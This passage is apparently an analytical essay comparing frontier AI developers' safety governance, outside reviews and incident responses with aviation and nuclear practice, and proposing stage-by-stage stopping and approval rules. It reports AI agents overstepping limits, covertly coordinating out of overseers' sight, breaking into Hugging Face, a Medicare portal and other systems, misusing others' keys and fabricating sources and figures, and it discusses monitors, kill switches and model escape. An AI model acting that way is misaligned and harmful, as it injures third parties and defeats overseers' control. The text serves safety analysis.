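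The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to June 3, 2026. They also sent a survey to the nine companies, and five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators as they liked. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

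| Company | Who makes the final decision, by its 2025 framework | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body | 20% | C |
| Meta | A leadership team | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Unclear | 16% | F |
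| Z.ai | No framework published | Not graded | D- |

In existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

These grades deserve some skepticism. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and it grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit it and whether they answered the institute's survey. SaferAI ranked G42's framework third after helping to write it, though it disclosed this. SaferAI did not apply its 65 criteria to a nuclear operator or an aircraft maker, so nobody knows what a good company in another industry would score. It assessed Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

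A larger problem is that outsiders can mostly grade only what companies write down. A company that ignores its detailed framework would therefore score better than a careful company with a short one. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check what companies tell it and knows too little about how they protect their models from theft to grade them on it. In 2016, Boeing had hazard classes, numerical limits and a signature for every decision, so it would probably have scored much better than any AI company.

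### What outside reviewers found

Learning more requires examining the companies from the inside. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done more of this than anyone else. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR has also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

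Anthropic gives reviewers the most information, because it publishes long reports on the risks from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. The section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, gives an argument for each, and then lists ways the assessment might be wrong. The report's main weakness is that it rates risks in words, so a regulator could not compare a rating of "low" with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

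The August report contained some bad news for the company. According to a security blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters that are meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been skeptical of these reports and had changed his mind, since Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. Aircraft makers do not normally publish their safety analyses, and the public learned how Boeing had assessed MCAS only after people had died. In this respect Anthropic does better than aviation. (American nuclear operators also have to publish much of their safety analysis, but the law gives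 them no choice.)

METR's reviewers were less satisfied with what the August report said about AI speeding up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains Anthropic's threshold for this as the point at which the company makes two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it added that the figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

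METR's own estimate for October was about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing. Anthropic therefore had some choice about which side of the threshold to put itself on, and it told the public that it was below. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, thought the threshold had probably been crossed by the time of the October assessment. On November 10 Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen in current ones.

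Anthropic had also updated this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. The new versions may well be better, but Anthropic could make the change itself, while an aircraft manufacturer that wants a different limit has to persuade the FAA.

METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for its October assessment, but most readers have to take its conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have given other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV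 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That is a reasonable defense, and nuclear regulators keep some details secret too. The terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although it removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything important.

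METR is more independent than the Boeing employees who checked Boeing's work. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported. It can also get companies to reconsider. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. But METR needs a company's invitation to do its work, and it could not have stopped Anthropic from using its models even if it had concluded in November that they were too dangerous to use.

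## What AI companies do after something goes wrong

No approval process catches everything, so dangerous industries also have to learn from their failures. Airlines and nuclear operators follow rules for doing so that took decades and many deaths to develop. AI companies had to improvise their response in 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' computers.

### How aviation and nuclear power learn

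When an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline has to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The board is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA, which it often criticizes. The companies' engineers help because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. It looks for causes and doesn't assign blame, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so people have less reason to keep quiet. The board can only make recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules.

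Investigators also learn from near misses, which do little harm but could have done much more. In December 1974, the pilots of a TWA flight approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but not TWA's. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

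Nuclear operators have less time to report incidents. They must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. They also belong to an industry body that inspects its members' plants and shares what each has learned with the others.

If a fault might affect every aircraft of one type, the FAA can ground them all. It grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after batteries failed on two aircraft, although nobody had died and investigators did not yet know the cause. The 787 did not carry passengers again until April, after Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

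### Failures that stay hidden

A hidden failure, like the flat spare tire in the MIRI essay, does no harm until an emergency. The essay also gives the example of a refinery valve meant to cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace. The valve isn't needed on an ordinary day, so it can jam without anyone noticing. When the furnace does malfunction, the jammed valve turns what would have been an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

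On February 25, 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically, and an operator had to shut it down by hand. Investigators then discovered that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. An operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment the system should have acted, so everyone assumed that the system had worked, and the company restarted the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later told all plants to review what had happened in any unplanned shutdown before starting up again.

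Engineers find hidden failures by testing for them. Suppose a valve has a 2% chance each year of jamming unnoticed. If staff test it every year, it will be jammed about 1% of the time, because a jam lasts half a year on average before the next test. If they test it every ten years, it will be jammed about 9% of the time.

People can also see a fault and gradually stop worrying about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Space Shuttle disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas burning them, but this happened on several early flights. Each time, engineers investigated, found that the joint had still held, and judged the risk acceptable, so after a few years they expected some damage.

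Freezing weather was forecast for Challenger's launch in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the rubber seals in the booster joints might work too slowly in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, but could not prove that a colder launch was unsafe. NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and a joint failed the next morning. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed procedures that had come to tolerate damage to the seals. She did not find that they had knowingly broken the rules. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization divides its work keeps the people making a decision from seeing what others know.

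### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed the first signs of trouble in late May. During training, agents that should have worked alone were leaving one another messages on an internal server, and some had reached the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

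This was very similar to Salem. People fixed the outage because it was obvious, but the agents' communication was hidden from the people in charge, and the company restarted without knowing what had gone wrong.

By July 8 the agents had found a new way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages over the next few days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

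Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The agents had meanwhile gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI noticed this on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI had systems to monitor its models' reasoning for misbehavior, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the system with hindsight while reviewing the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would catch new kinds of misbehavior.

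It is harder to say whether OpenAI had normalized deviance. Models have cheated on tasks for years, usually in trivial ways, and OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Staff who see odd behavior every week may well stop reporting it. But structural secrecy fits the published account better, because one team had seen the warning signs and the people who restarted the tests had not. (Warning signs also look much clearer once you know which ones mattered.)

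Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. The three called this access an excellent precedent.

In the longer version of their findings, published by METR (2026), the investigators openly describe the limits of their work. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Air accident investigators would find it strange to be allowed to study what the pilots were thinking but not whether the cockpit alarms worked. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken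 part in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. It now requires monitoring for tests in which its more capable models can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

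### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had noticed. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), the agent was researching medical spending when it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

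OpenAI's security team, reviewing past runs, had recorded the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told the government 29 days later, on September 10, by emailing an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. By then, 84 days had passed since the breach. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

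The government was slow as well. Staff checked the inbox once a day, did not confirm the flaw until September 15, and informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about the breach later that month and called it "obviously unacceptable", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the agent.

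In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response. A week later Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would report future breaches immediately, add monitoring during training and review tests going back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support laws requiring reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

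### Similar events at Anthropic

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. One model got into a live database. Another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. The earliest incident dated from April (Willison, 2026), so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

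*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed outside companies' misconfigured test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. An attack on a real computer is less worrying if the model was told the computer was simulated than if it recognized that the computer belonged to a stranger, though the harm to the owner may be the same. The METR and Redwood investigators found that OpenAI's agents had recognized that their attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway.

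Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of past runs, and across that many, even a much lower rate could mean many break-ins.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | July 2026 | June 2026 | April to July 2026 |
| **Harm** | Limited private data taken; dozens of servers compromised | Unpublished statistics and internal files read | Unauthorized access to three organizations; malicious software on 15 systems |
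| **Delay** | OpenAI told Hugging Face about ten days after the first break-in | 84 days until an email to the government | Up to about three months before Anthropic disclosed it |
| **Who investigated** | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | OpenAI and the Australian government | Anthropic |
| **What changed** | Training paused, more monitoring and isolation | Promises of immediate notice and a wider review | Temporary halt in training, tighter security |

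The changes in the last column come from the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary that gives few details.

### How the responses compare

In some ways the AI companies did better than the older industries. OpenAI disclosed its incident two days after its own alarm and published a technical report five weeks later, whereas an air crash investigation usually takes a year or more. Because OpenAI had found a problem, Anthropic looked for problems of its own and encouraged other companies to do the same. United's warning never reached TWA's pilots before the 1974 crash, but OpenAI's reached Anthropic within two days. That happened only because OpenAI had made the warning public. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in May, Anthropic might have found its April incident two months sooner.

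The pause in training also resembles grounding aircraft. It was expensive, and no regulator had ordered it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, was still available to the public. OpenAI says that the instructions and software around the public version can make it over 100 times less likely to attack other systems in the same test. This is a reasonable argument for leaving it on sale, but in aviation the FAA would have checked the figure and decided whether the product could stay in use.

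The companies did worst at disclosing incidents promptly. In early September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had never disclosed this and promised a system for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Meta and Moonshot have also disclosed incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

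OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on September 16, with the first six cases. In one, a model had found the answer to a question about the size of lakes but needed a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that in another, a model searched for other people's access keys, used them without permission, and made up the earnings figures it was looking for when it still couldn't find them. The list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October, Fortune reported, and few companies in any industry publish their own failures in this much detail.

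Under the new system, any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six working days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) noted that the attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case. The Medicare breach was not among the first six cases, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests it was left out because cases affecting outsiders are published more slowly for security reasons.

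Waiting to publish a flaw until someone has fixed it is sensible, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim. Nuclear operators have the least time to report the most serious events, and they report them before they understand them. OpenAI's timetable allows more time for more serious cases. The company intends to publish an initial notice of slow-track cases "as soon as possible", which will be good enough if it acts as Kwon promised. But the promise is voluntary, and the company decides which cases to publish.

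Employees also have nothing like NASA's reporting system. A worried researcher can tell a manager, whose company is competing to release the next model, or resign and tell a journalist. Neither is a good way to collect reports of small oddities, like the messages OpenAI's team saw in May.

### Trial and error

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, resigned. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that the stakes of its inevitable failures were growing as its technology became more capable (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). A company that fixes problems only as they emerge will always have some it hasn't fixed yet. Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough layers of protection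 that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), but he warned of a "broken" company culture (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Robinson's evidence included the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. As with the refinery's fuel valve, nobody finds out on an ordinary day that a kill switch is broken unless they test it.

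His argument also has to account for learning, which should make a company's failures rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation of models fails half as often as the last, but each failure does three times as much damage. Expected damage then grows by half each generation, reaching about 7.6 times its original level after five. If each generation instead failed a quarter as often as the last, expected damage would fall to about 24% of its original level after five. So trial and error can work if the company learns fast enough. But in both cases a single failure would by then do 243 times as much damage as at the start, and if the damage keeps growing, even one failure will eventually be too harmful to accept.

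OpenAI made its case for "iterative deployment" long before Robinson's essay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that releasing steadily more capable systems was better than a sudden jump, because it gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company learn from how each system behaves. On this view, faults will appear anyway, and it is better to find them while models are too weak to do much harm than to work in secret until everything seems perfect and risk finding the worst fault in the most powerful model.

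The events of July partly support this. Amodei treats the attack as a near miss that did little economic damage and hurt nobody. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, it was very lucky that the agents misbehaved in 2026 rather than a year or two later. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

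However, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Gradual release did not expose its faults, and the safeguards on public models might have hidden them from customers. It helped that the model was still fairly weak when the company tested it. This supports increasing capability in small steps, which a company can do without selling anything.

Aircraft makers also learn by trial and error, but their test flights carry no passengers. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster each time. Instruments record each flight, and engineers study the measurements before they allow the next step. The engineers decide beforehand what would make them stop. OpenAI also proceeded in steps in 2026, but it skipped some of the analysis between them.

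OpenAI's approach is right for faults that are easy to see and to undo. Nobody would have predicted a made-up citation about lakes, however carefully they planned, and it did little harm. Robinson is right about failures that may stay hidden or can't be reversed, and about any model so much more capable than its predecessor that the old one's behavior is a poor guide. His comparison with airlines and nuclear operators has a weakness, though. They learned much of what they know from disasters, and they knew which parts to duplicate because those parts had failed. Nobody yet knows what a second, independent layer of alignment would consist of.

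But that doesn't excuse leaving monitors off during a dangerous test or restarting before anyone understands what went wrong, since other industries solved those problems long ago. OpenAI has conceded some of this. When it published its first six cases, its new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed".

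## What a responsible developer would do at each stage

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began writing clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart. A company could write such rules for every stage of a model's life before anything goes wrong. Any developer could adopt the procedure in the table below without waiting for a law or for its rivals. In this procedure, the head of safety reports to the board, so the chief executive cannot simply overrule a refusal.

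| Stage | Decision | Evidence needed | Who may say no | Sign that the step is a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether to start | A risk limit, a forecast of the model's abilities, stopping rules, security fit for the finished model | Head of safety, board | Managers announce the model before anyone has made the forecast |
| During training | Whether to continue | Monitoring, and tests at fixed intervals | Anyone on the safety team on duty | Staff dismiss every alert within minutes |
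| Before internal deployment | What the model may do and reach inside the company | A safety case for internal use | Head of safety | Staff are already using the model when the case arrives |
| Before release | Who outside gets access, and on what terms | A safety case for release, and outside tests | Head of safety, board | The case is the previous model's with the name changed |
| In use | Whether to keep the model available | Incidents, drills, measured failures of the safeguards | Safety team on duty | Reports appear on time and nothing ever changes |

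### Before training

A company loses least by deciding against a model before training it, when it has not yet spent the money or promised anything to customers. Amodei made this kind of decision in November, when he chose to postpone a training run by at least six weeks. To make such decisions consistently, managers need to know how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no written limit still operates with some limit, so it may as well write it down.

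*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies set a limit on risk, use it to choose their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for managers to persuade themselves later that whatever risk they found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

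The biological weapons example can show how to get from a limit to a threshold. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone kill very many people. As before, there is one serious attempt a year, and a working weapon has a 10% chance of killing that many. Without safeguards, the highest acceptable chance that the model turns a failed attempt into a working weapon is

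(1 / 10,000) / (1 × 100% × 10%) = 0.1%.

With safeguards that stop 95% of attackers, it is

(1 / 10,000) / (1 × 5% × 10%) = 2%.

The company therefore needs two thresholds. Above 0.1% it should not release the model without the safeguards, and above 2% it should not release the model even with them. The company in the earlier example had only the 2% threshold, so it left a fairly dangerous model without safeguards.

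Chances this small are hard to measure. If n people attempt a task and all fail, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that the success rate with its model was under 2%, the company would need a trial in which 150 novices all failed. To show that it was under 0.1%, it would need 3,000. The company could run the first trial but probably not the second, so it would have to add the safeguards as a precaution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had reached its High threshold for biology.

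A company can easily write down a risk limit, and the main drawback is that critics and courts can quote it later. That may be why none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had published one. Limits have a good record in aviation, but regulators set and enforce them there, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them for AI too. A company's own limit is a stopgap, but even a generous one, such as 1 in 1,000, would let outsiders object before the training run instead of after it.

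Security also has to come first. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model without the company's monitoring. RAND grades security from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most capable states. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a standard slightly above level 2 for misuse risks, with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

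The July version of Anthropic's policy recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once AI dramatically accelerates AI research. In November, the company said it had met its threshold for this. But Anthropic itself had promised only ambitious research projects on security, along with better monitoring and testing. It would be fairer to the public for a developer to have the security in place before it has the model that needs it.

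Many of the measures are ordinary. Anthropic has described plans to require more than one person's approval for access to model weights, to grant that access only temporarily, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The American military has long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, though weights are much easier to copy than warheads. A company can also limit how fast data leaves its network. If the weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at only one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them out. These measures make researchers' work slower and less convenient, and no one knows how much of a burden level 5 would be, because RAND thought it was not yet possible.

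### During training

A stopping rule has to specify what will trigger a halt, who will order it, and what evidence will allow a restart. Large drug trials already have such rules, under which an independent committee monitors the results and recommends stopping if they cross a limit set beforehand. In December 2006, one of these committees found that 82 patients taking Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

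Some AI companies have similar but vaguer rules. METR, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published policies. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

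This rule has already affected what OpenAI does. In early August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

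However, "sufficiently minimized" lets the company decide when to restart. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated back to 2023. An old document may well need rewriting, and the changes OpenAI had announced by then were stricter. But companies will be most tempted to loosen a rule just as a model reaches its threshold. A simple remedy is to apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to the next model.

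Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that outsiders could check to detect when AI research is accelerating. A company would set it off if its models improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for three months or more. On a combined score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points in the 134 days before April 7, 2026, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, too slow to set off the trigger. But a company could avoid the trigger by delaying a release, and the score shows an acceleration only after it has happened.

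Monitoring during training is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes lightweight detectors that check everything a model generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. That is a substantial delay in a close race, but the company survived it.

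Even a good monitor is useless if staff stop believing its alerts. If 199 of every 200 are false alarms, staff will soon learn to dismiss them, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding pictures of guns and knives to X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An AI company could plant realistic violations among its training runs and count how many its staff catch.

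### Before internal deployment

Staff should not use a new model widely until someone has written a safety case for that use and someone else has tried to refute the case. Google DeepMind (2025) adopted safety cases in February and said it would make a model with dangerous capabilities generally available only if an internal governance body had approved the model's safety case. In a September update, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research.

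M is a hypothetical model that will work as a coding agent inside the company. Here is an outline of a case that M has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of copying its own weights to a computer outside the company over three months of use.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Highest rate the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| M rarely tries | M had an opportunity in 20,000 test tasks and never took it | 1 attempt in 6,700 tasks |
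| If M tries, the barriers hold | Testers tried to get out 300 times and failed | 1% of attempts |
| If the barriers fail, monitors catch M in time | Staff staged 300 escapes and the monitors caught them all | 1% of escapes |

The last column uses the same 3/n rule as before. If M carries out 10 million tasks in three months, the expected number of escapes could be as high as

10,000,000 × (3 / 20,000) × 1% × 1% = 0.15.

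This is 1,500 times the limit. The true figure is probably much lower, because the three rates are unlikely to all be at their highest, but the tests do not establish that. With ten times as many tests of each kind and the same perfect results, the figure would fall to 1.5 in 10,000, still slightly above the limit.

The first row's assumption that M behaves at work as it does in tests is a bigger weakness than the number of tests. If M can recognize a test and behaves well only then, 20,000 clean results are no evidence of how often it will try at work. The second row is also weak because human testers try only the tricks that humans think of. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a much longer safety case, lists a similar objection as unresolved. An AI system may use strategies that no human would, so comparing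 its abilities with a human's may understate the risk, and nobody has a better measure. That safety case therefore relies mostly on controls around the system and much less on the claim that the system can't do harm.

The company in this example should do the same. It could put M on machines that have no connection to the ones holding the weights. M would then have to break into a separate system before it could copy them, and engineers could test that separation without trusting M. The company could also give M fewer tasks at first. A safety case is most useful when it leads to changes like these, rather than just better wording.

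However, Touzet and colleagues stress that safety cases do not replace risk models, because a safety case is written to support a particular claim rather than to find every path to harm. Even if M never leaves the company's network, for example, it might still do something terrible.

A small team could probably write a case like this in a few weeks, so the main drawback is the delay. There is some evidence from the offshore oil industry that writing one is worthwhile. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, although the industry made many other changes at the same time.

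### Before release

When a company releases a model, it chooses how many people get access and on what terms. This can matter as much as what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues try to put figures on it for cybercrime, by multiplying the number of extra attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assume that a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed six out of ten simulated attacks on a company's network, would add a tenth as many again if anyone could use it. With a 60% chance of success and $4 million of damage each time, the extra harm is

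5,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophe. To get below $1 billion, the company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They estimate that ordinary safety filters would leave $39 billion of harm, while limiting access to vetted customers would leave about $0.3 billion.

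They describe most of these inputs as illustrative guesses, and the totals are hard to believe. The same method gives about $50 billion a year for a model that never completes the simulated attack, mostly from phishing and other simple scams. Every capable model on sale would therefore exceed the limit, which makes the limit useless for choosing between them. The method also ignores the help that AI gives to defenders, who probably benefit most against simple scams. But the structure is good, because it shows a company what it has to measure. Instead of saying only "we vet our customers", the company has to make the testable claim that vetting keeps out more than 98% of the danger.

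Under the proposed threshold for hacking, a model would need extra safeguards as soon as it could complete the whole simulated attack even some of the time, regardless of the dollar figures. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten attempts, and OpenAI's own rules required safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did much better, but Anthropic had dropped hacking from its list of thresholds two months earlier, so no rule in its policy applied and its managers could decide what to do about the danger.

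A company that publishes the weights should assume that someone will remove every safeguard, and test the model in that state.

The head of safety should have to sign every release, and the board should have to approve the hardest ones. Anthropic has a useful rule that executives cannot alone approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree. Outside testers need the model early enough for their findings to change the decision, which is unlikely if they get it three days before a launch the company has already advertised.

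### In use

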